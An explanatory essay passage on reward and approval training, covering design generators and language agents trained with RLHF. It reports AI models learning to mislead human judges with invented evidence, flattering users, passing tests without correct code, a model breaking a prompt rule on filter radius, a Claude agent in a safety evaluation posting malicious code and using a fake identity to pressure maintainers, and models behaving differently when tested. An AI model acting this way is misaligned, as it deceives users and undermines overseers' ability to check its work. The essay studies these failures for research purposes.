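Training with the simulator reward improved both the stability of the objects and the fidelity of their shapes. The gain in fidelity probably didn't come from penalizing unstable objects, because ordinary training on stable objects produced the same fidelity score. In a separate sample of 800 objects, Li and colleagues found no significant correlation between stability and fidelity. Because the two goals did not compete, this problem was easier than fitting luxurious furniture into a small room.

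The size of the improvement depends on the simulator. In a second simulator, Isaac Gym, 97.3% of the original generator's objects already stood, and DRO raised that to 99.6%. Harder subjects failed more often. On photographs of motorcycles on kickstands, DRO raised the share of stable objects only from 44% to 58%.

Nothing in the reward protected appearance. Li and colleagues trained only the part of TRELLIS that sets an object's coarse shape, left the part that adds detail unchanged, and stopped training early. With longer DPO training, the generator began to put a flat base under its objects to keep them from toppling. Extending DRO from 4,000 to 5,000 steps nearly doubled the distance from the true shape, to 0.0853, without improving stability.

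The researchers also 3D-printed some of the objects, and their photographs show the prints standing. They don't report how many they printed or how many fell, so we can't tell from the prints how often the result holds outside the simulator.

Standing up is also just a small part of function, since a chair can stand on its own but collapse under a person. Later work adds other criteria. *HSImul3R* (2026), which reconstructs people interacting with objects, also requires the whole scene to come to rest and the person to actually touch the object. *Rollback-Free Stable Brick Structures Generation* (2026) adds up scores for collisions, connections between bricks, interlocking and how well the structure matches a target shape. *3D Generation for Embodied AI and Robotic Simulation* (2026), a survey, considers this kind of training more principled than repairing each object afterward, which takes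 extra time and can distort the shape.

### Removing bad wheels before people choose

In some design tools, people steer the search by repeatedly picking the option they like best. *Learning Feasibility-Aware Latent Spaces for Preference-Based Exploration of Procedural Automotive Wheel Designs* (Owaki, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) restricted such a search to car wheels that had passed a set of checks.

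Nine settings control spoke shape in their system, giving 2,450,000 combinations. The researchers discarded spokes that missed the hub or rim, stuck out beyond the rim or crossed themselves. They then simulated pressure on the rim for wheels with five to ten spokes, and kept a design only if the software could calculate its stress and deformation every time. That left 30,502 designs, or about 1.2%. The check set no limit on stress, so a wheel could pass but be too weak to drive on.

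Next, they trained a neural network to describe the remaining designs with five numbers instead of nine settings. In simulated searches, this made it easier to reach a target shape and raised the share of feasible suggestions. Compressing the full, unscreened set of designs the same way made both results worse. The benefit therefore came from the screening, not from having fewer numbers to adjust.

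Forty people then tried the restricted and original versions. They saw a target wheel and chose the closest of four suggestions, 20 times for each of ten targets. With the restricted version, their results matched the targets more closely and more of the suggestions were feasible. Both differences were far larger than chance would explain. People also answered slightly faster, averaging 5.5 seconds instead of 5.8.

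Some suggestions in the restricted version were still infeasible, because the five numbers can describe shapes between the designs that passed. A final feasibility check would catch these. The check would matter more if a generator were trained on people's choices, because strong optimization can turn a small share of infeasible designs into a much larger one.

The study also can't show whether screening excludes wheels that people would have wanted. All the targets came from the 30,502 designs that passed screening, and participants matched a given shape instead of following their own taste. Owaki and colleagues warn that narrow rules could exclude unconventional but valuable designs, and they recommend letting experts inspect what the screening removed.

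### Asking a structural optimizer for a certain look

Topology optimization directly optimizes how well a structure functions. An engineer specifies the loads, the supports and the amount of material, and a program works out where to put the material to make the structure as stiff as possible. The results often look striking, but the engineer has no direct way to specify a particular style.

In *TO-Agents*, Stewart, Chen and Ahmed (2026) used language models to handle a designer's request for a phone stand and a beam with branches like a tree. After each run of the optimizer, one model looked at pictures of the structure and changed the optimizer's settings, and another scored the new structure from 1 to 5. Each attempt allowed four revisions.

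In each task, 6 of 10 attempts produced at least one design that met the designer's request. When the model that chose the settings saw neither pictures nor earlier results, only 1 of 10 phone-stand attempts succeeded. A difference that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time.

The optimizer maximizes stiffness only for the settings it receives, and the model could change all of them. In one successful attempt, the model cut the material from 15% of the available volume to 2%. This made the stand more branched, but a structure with so much less material would normally be less stiff. The scoring model was told to judge only appearance, so its scores did not account for stiffness. Stewart and colleagues compared the designs by appearance and did not report how stiffness changed. They added solid supports to the best stands and printed several, but reported no load tests.

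The model also broke a rule in its prompt, which set a minimum of 1.5 for the filter radius to keep parts from becoming too thin. In one attempt with the beam, it proposed 1.0 and then 0.5 before returning to 1.5. A rule in a prompt is therefore weaker than a gate, although software could easily have rejected the forbidden values. The model had only 7 billion parameters, and stronger models might follow the rule more reliably.

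The scores for looks were uncertain too. Four people rated the same designs, and the scoring model gave exactly the same rating as a person 32% of the time for the stand and 20% for the beam. For the beam, that was no better than chance.

A generator asked for a certain look can also imitate a feature instead of building it. *Generating Physically Sound Designs from Text and a Set of Physical Constraints* (2026) compares two methods of adding windows to a structure. One painted the windows onto solid material, while the other left real openings. A score based on pictures could reward both equally.

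### Lost novelty and missing rules

Training a generator to favor feasible designs does not always reduce novelty. In *Towards Goal, Feasibility, and Diversity-Oriented Deep Generative Models in Design*, Regenwetter and Ahmed (2022) trained a generator of bicycle frames by multiplying each frame's performance score by its predicted chance of being feasible. The share of feasible frames was 95.9%, up from 87.1% for an earlier generator that ignored feasibility. Novelty stayed the same, and the designs became more varied. But the researchers had also changed how they scored performance. Adding the feasibility prediction without that change lowered the feasible share to 82.5%, so the prediction alone does not explain the improvement.

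Rules are more likely to remove good designs when they describe what designs usually look like instead of what they must do. The best drones in the earlier experiment had unusual shapes. A rule requiring propellers level with the body would have removed the better drone in the two-drone problem, while a rule about lift and hover time would have kept it.

Adding a gate also doesn't necessarily lead to better designs. In *Panini* (2026), which generates robot bodies, a gate reduced the number of physics simulations needed to find a feasible body but did not improve the best one found. As the requirements became stricter, the search without the gate went from needing 1.8 tries to 124, while the search with the gate still needed only one simulation.

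Unwritten rules are harder to enforce. One of Yang and colleagues' test rooms was a musician's studio with a grand piano. FlairGPT's layout had less overlap than Design-MLLM's (0.31% compared with 0.45%), and nothing extended beyond the walls. But the piano's keyboard faced the wall, so nobody could play it. A collision check passes this room, so a gate built on that check would too.

The checks on car wheels were similarly incomplete, leaving out cornering, impacts and metal fatigue, among other things. A gate built from such checks protects only the functions they measure. Approval decides which designs win among the wheels that pass, so training could favor thin, elegant spokes that crack after a year.

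### When looks are part of the function

For some products, appearance is much of what the user wants. A poster has to attract attention, and a bedroom meant to feel calm fails if it feels cluttered. When function and looks overlap this much, it makes less sense to set a minimum for function and then maximize looks. A weighted sum of the two may describe the goal better.

*GDB-Reward* (2026) trains a language model to write graphic design prompts for an image generator, using a weighted reward for visual quality, faithful rendering and correct placement. The combined score was 0.530 with the full reward, 0.498 without visual quality, 0.491 without faithful rendering and 0.523 without placement. The trained model's designs followed the specification more closely, for example by using the requested colors, but they were not consistently more attractive.

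Even a poster has some requirements that looks can't make up for. If a concert's date runs off the edge of the page, people won't know when to come. A program can check the position of the text before a preference model scores the rest.

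## Do language agents trained on approval fail in the same way?

Developers also train language models on human approval, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The procedure is much the same as for image generators, except that people compare written answers. Language agents, meaning language models that answer questions or carry out tasks such as writing code, might therefore also learn to please people without doing the job.

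Three behaviors can raise a language agent's score without improving its work:

| Behavior | Example | What it wins over |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Calling a user's weak business plan brilliant | The user |
| Making wrong work convincing | Backing a wrong answer with invented statistics | A person checking the work |
| Gaming a test | Writing a program that handles only the inputs in the test | An automatic test |

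A language agent can seek a person's approval through flattery or through wrong work that looks convincing. Examples of agents gaming tests are not evidence about approval training, because those agents aren't seeking a person's approval. An attractive room with a blocked door most resembles convincing wrong work, because people approve of it without noticing that it fails.

### Wrong answers that people accept

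*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the founding experiment on work that is convincing but wrong. In its question-answering task, a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. The researchers trained this model with two different preference models. One was based on votes from Chatbot Arena, where users compare two models' answers, and the other on human judgments of similar arguments.

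In the programming task, another model of the same size solved algorithm problems. The researchers had too few human judgments of programs to train a preference model, so they rewarded the model when its program passed the two easiest tests for each problem. They chose this reward because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs by using two or three simple tests.

People then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. For the questions, 35 people had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. For the programs, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes each and could run the code on their own inputs. The last column shows how often they accepted wrong outputs.

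| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three setups. After the agents were trained on judgments of arguments, the judges did worse than chance, much like the people who chose drones from renderings.

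The judges' comments suggest why. The original model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence, while the trained model's were more consistent and its invented evidence more believable. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read, so judges relied more on running tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed all three tests that a judge wrote but only 33% of the problem's full test set. The original model's program passed 58%, but its clear structure let the judge spot a missing condition.

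As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained the models on the true reward, which was for choosing the correct answer or passing every test. Correctness rose, but approval rose only slightly or fell, and people accepted wrong outputs far less often than after approval training. On the question-answering task, this reward didn't improve the arguments, so judges often said they were unsure.

The control is strong evidence that the choice of reward mattered, because the training method stayed the same. Approval could also mislead a developer choosing between models, since the model trained for correctness gained less approval than the one trained for approval.

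The programming result is harder to classify because the training reward came from an automatic test that the researchers had designed to imitate human judgment. The model learned to game that test, and the effect carried over to human-written tests it had never seen.

### A judge without the passage

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reran part of the experiment and found serious problems in the question-answering task. During training, the preference models received the question, the answers and the argument, but not the passage, so they couldn't determine which answer was right. The language model received only the first 482 tokens (word fragments) of passages that averaged about 5,000. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer.

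The model had little chance of finding the right answer, so it could raise its score mainly by arguing better. In the rerun, it learned to choose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

Chandna and colleagues then gave the full passage to both the language model and the preference model. They also switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had it reason before answering. With these changes, training on the Chatbot Arena reward raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they removed the added text but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. Access to the full passage therefore accounted for most of the gain.

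This is good evidence that the original setup exaggerated the problem, but it doesn't settle whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so people might still have accepted more of the remaining wrong answers. They retrained the model in only one of the three setups. In the programming task, they found that about a third of the problem descriptions were also missing their endings, and that a limit on program length might have encouraged dense code.

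Wen and colleagues defended the missing information as realistic, because human reviewers often lack time to read everything. That defense may or may not be fair for language models, but it fits visual design, where a preference model that sees only pictures lacks information even when the training code has no bugs. The missing information makes the experiment weaker evidence about typical language models but a closer match for design generators.

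The corrected experiment also suggests that giving evaluators the relevant information can help. Once the language model and its judge both had access to the passage, finding the right answer became a good way to raise the score. The performance figures in the drone experiment likewise gave people the information they needed to choose well.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in its chatbot ChatGPT, noticeably more flattering. The company's detailed account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how the model also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. (Sycophancy is researchers' usual term for flattery and excessive agreement.)

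The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent information. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked helpful alone, but that together they had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. The company noted that users' ratings can favor agreeable answers.

Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off, and several worried about its tone, but nobody explicitly flagged flattery, and no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI released the model because users had responded well.

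OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT‑4o on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, early use had convinced the company that the model was behaving badly, so it changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. In its statement *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the behavior to too much focus on short-term feedback.

The case shows that approval measures can miss a problem that a few careful testers sense. It is weaker evidence that the thumbs-up reward caused the problem, because OpenAI changed several things at once and published no comparison with a version trained without that reward.

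### How much flattery comes from approval training?

Some developers release a copy of their language model from each stage of training, which allows a more direct test. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) compared such copies of three open models. Before preference training, each model had learned to predict text and then to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning). The table shows how often the models flattered users before and after preference training.

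| Behavior | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a correct answer when the user objects | 53.4% → 48.0% | 60.5% → 63.8% | 50.9% → 45.1% |
| Agreeing with the user's stated opinion | 91.8% → 91.8% | 79.6% → 81.8% | 84.8% → 92.0% |
| Excessive validation in personal and moral advice | 76.6% → 74.2% | 83.9% → 87.9% | 74.5% → 73.7% |

Preference training raised flattery in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, but the average change across all nine was close to zero. Most of the flattery was present before preference training, and supervised fine-tuning had caused much of the rise in validation and in agreement with users' opinions. In OLMo 3, the largest late increase in agreement with users' opinions came after preference training, in a stage that rewarded answers a program could check.

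Design research mostly lacks before-and-after comparisons like this one, which is evidence against blaming approval training for all flattery. But the models were small, and stronger models had written many of the example answers. Those stronger models had gone through preference training, so they could have passed on flattery they learned from it. Yang, Zehr and colleagues could not measure this because the developers of the strongest models don't publish their training data.

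People's choices lean slightly toward more agreeable answers. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) scored how agreeable answers were in three datasets of human choices. In the Chatbot Arena data, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one in 28% of pairs, less agreeable in 20% and equally agreeable in the rest. The gap was similar in a second dataset and almost absent in the third.

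Much of this agreement was also deserved, since many users had made valid claims. When users' moral or interpersonal claims were invalid, voters on Chatbot Arena favored the more agreeable answer by 23 percentage points, but annotators for Community Alignment, a dataset designed to represent diverse values, slightly favored the less agreeable one.

Even a slight preference for agreeable answers could matter under strong optimization. With ties excluded, the Chatbot Arena figures imply a Bradley–Terry score gap of about 0.36 in favor of the more agreeable answer. At the KL optimum, that gap would multiply the odds of an agreeable answer by 1.4 at β = 1, but by about 37 at β = 0.1. Yang, Zehr and colleagues measured much smaller changes, perhaps because real training optimizes less strongly or because other qualities outweighed agreement.

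People may also like only some kinds of flattery. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) describes four studies in which people viewed models more positively when the models showed excitement, but not when they were obsequious. Training a model on approval scores that reflected these reactions would encourage excitement but not obsequiousness.

Flattery remains measurable in newer models. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), conversations with GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o contained more flattery than criticism on average across 30 tasks. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports low average sycophancy in 8,830 responses from several generations of Google's Gemini models. More sycophantic responses tended to be less accurate (a correlation of 0.40). However, the same automatic judge scored both qualities at once, so its errors could have inflated this correlation.

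### Code that passes its tests but fails review

Coding agents can produce work that looks finished because it passes the available tests. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, studied code changes proposed by agents released between mid-2024 and late 2025 for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. According to The Decoder, four developers who maintain three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-generated changes. They would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions.

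METR cautions that the agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human developer would. Code that works can also be rejected. In METR's earlier *Research Update* (2025), agents attempted 18 real tasks and often wrote working code that needed better tests, formatting or overall quality before anyone could use it.

Other patches pass their tasks' tests but are wrong. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes 484 such patches. The researchers wrote 493 more tests, which caught 264 of them, or 55%. OpenAI has pointed out that tests can also reject correct solutions if they were written to confirm one particular fix.

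Tests leave out some requirements. *Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches* (2026) describes patches that follow the request and pass every test but break a rule known only to experts in the field. The piano whose keyboard faced the wall is a similar case.

Human reviewers don't always check beyond the tests. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' attempts to make software run faster. Only one fix in nine included a test of performance. In most fixes that maintainers accepted, the included tests also passed on the old, slow code, so they couldn't show that the fix did anything. The researchers found no sign that including a test made maintainers more likely to accept a fix.

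These studies show that agents produce flawed code and that tests and reviewers sometimes miss the flaws. They don't show that approval training made the flaws more common, because none of them compared models with and without that training. A flawed patch that passes an automatic test may be a mistake or a case of gaming the test, and it isn't an attempt to win approval just because a person later accepts it.

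### Feedback after the consequences

Asking for approval later can make it more informative. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) studied chatbots that advise people on purchases. The chatbot can see each product's features, but the customer has to ask about them. If customers rate the chatbot before they receive the product, it can earn a high rating by falsely claiming that a television has 8K resolution.

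The researchers compared training the chatbot on immediate ratings with training it on delayed ratings. Another language model played the customer in both cases. For the delayed ratings, the simulated customer decided whether to buy, learned whether the product met the requirement, and then rated the chatbot. The researchers call this hindsight simulation.

They measured how well each customer actually did with a "true utility" score. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying an unsuitable product scores −1. For a suitable product, the score is

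utility = lowest price of any suitable product / price paid

so a customer who pays $500 when a suitable television was available for $400 scores 0.8. As training on immediate ratings continued, simulated customers became more satisfied while their true utility fell below zero. With delayed ratings, both improved.

The researchers then tested the trained chatbots on 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. Participants rated the chatbot once after deciding whether to buy and again after learning how the purchase turned out.

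| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally before they knew the outcome, so a developer with only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the more honest one. However, the task was unusually clear-cut because a table of features showed whether each product was suitable. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that consequences are harder to simulate when they unfold over many stages.

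Testing a design before asking for approval works in a similar way, but a design simulator's errors are a greater risk. Liang and colleagues argue that their method can tolerate errors in the simulated outcome because the chatbot's words can't influence those errors. A design simulator takes the design as input, so training can find designs that exploit its errors, as with the floating solar panels described earlier.

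### Christiano's warning, and reasons for doubt

In lectures in November 2026, Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, warned that training gives AI systems an incentive to score highly on tasks instead of teaching them to help people (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). They said increasingly complex systems are learning to game the grading. Christiano drew a much broader conclusion from this gap between scores and real help, saying there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years.

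Field's main example was a Claude agent in a safety evaluation. To complete its assigned challenge, the agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where developers share software. When human maintainers stood in the way, it created a second identity that posed as a user and argued for accepting the code. The agent sought people's approval to complete its task, but Field's article doesn't connect this behavior to approval training.

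Other researchers give reasons to doubt such a strong conclusion, at least where it rests on RLHF. Yang, Zehr and colleagues found that preference training had small and inconsistent effects on flattery. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they doubt that the 2024 experiment shows how strongly ordinary training produces that behavior. In their corrected version of the experiment, training on approval made the model more accurate.

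Neither group studied takeover or used models as capable as the ones Christiano has in mind. Their results are evidence about how often approval training goes wrong today, while his forecast depends on what more capable systems will do. According to *Paul Christiano*, Patel's (2026) introduction to an interview with him, Christiano expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models. But he doesn't think any single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligent system under control.

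### Where the parallel holds

The central weakness of approval training, for both language agents and image generators, is that the judge sees only the surface of the work. A judge with three minutes to read a long passage may miss a false argument, and one looking at a picture of a chair can't see a weak joint. The robot hand that seemed to grasp an object showed that a system can deceive the judge without using language.

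Language agents and image generators differ more in how they can adapt to the person judging them. Training adapts both to the average preferences in the data, but a language agent can also adapt to an individual while it is in use. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a profile of the user directly before a question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points on average across 14 models, with no further training. An image generator that receives only a prompt can't tailor its pictures to a particular rater, because it makes the same range of pictures whoever is looking.

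This difference also affects testing. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, quotes Christiano as saying that AI systems can recognize a test and adjust to what they believe the evaluator wants. A language agent may therefore behave better in a test than in ordinary use. A picture generator that draws blocked doors in 10% of rooms should do so about as often in a test if the prompts are similar.

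Much of a language agent's work is easier to check than a picture. A program can be wrong in ways its author never considered, but anyone can run it on new inputs, and reviewers can read its code. Most pictures can't be checked in comparable ways. Room layouts and CAD parts fall in between, since software can measure and simulate them but can't fully reproduce their use. In this respect, a design generator is more like a coding agent than an image generator, and its tests are incomplete too.

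The line between the two kinds of system is less clear when a language model produces the design, because it can supply an argument along with the picture. Some of the room-planning models that Yang, Mao and Wang tested wrote about maximizing natural light while putting tall storage units in front of the windows. A confident explanation like that might persuade a person who would otherwise have noticed the blocked windows. Researchers could measure the effect by showing the same layouts to two groups of raters and giving only one group the explanation.
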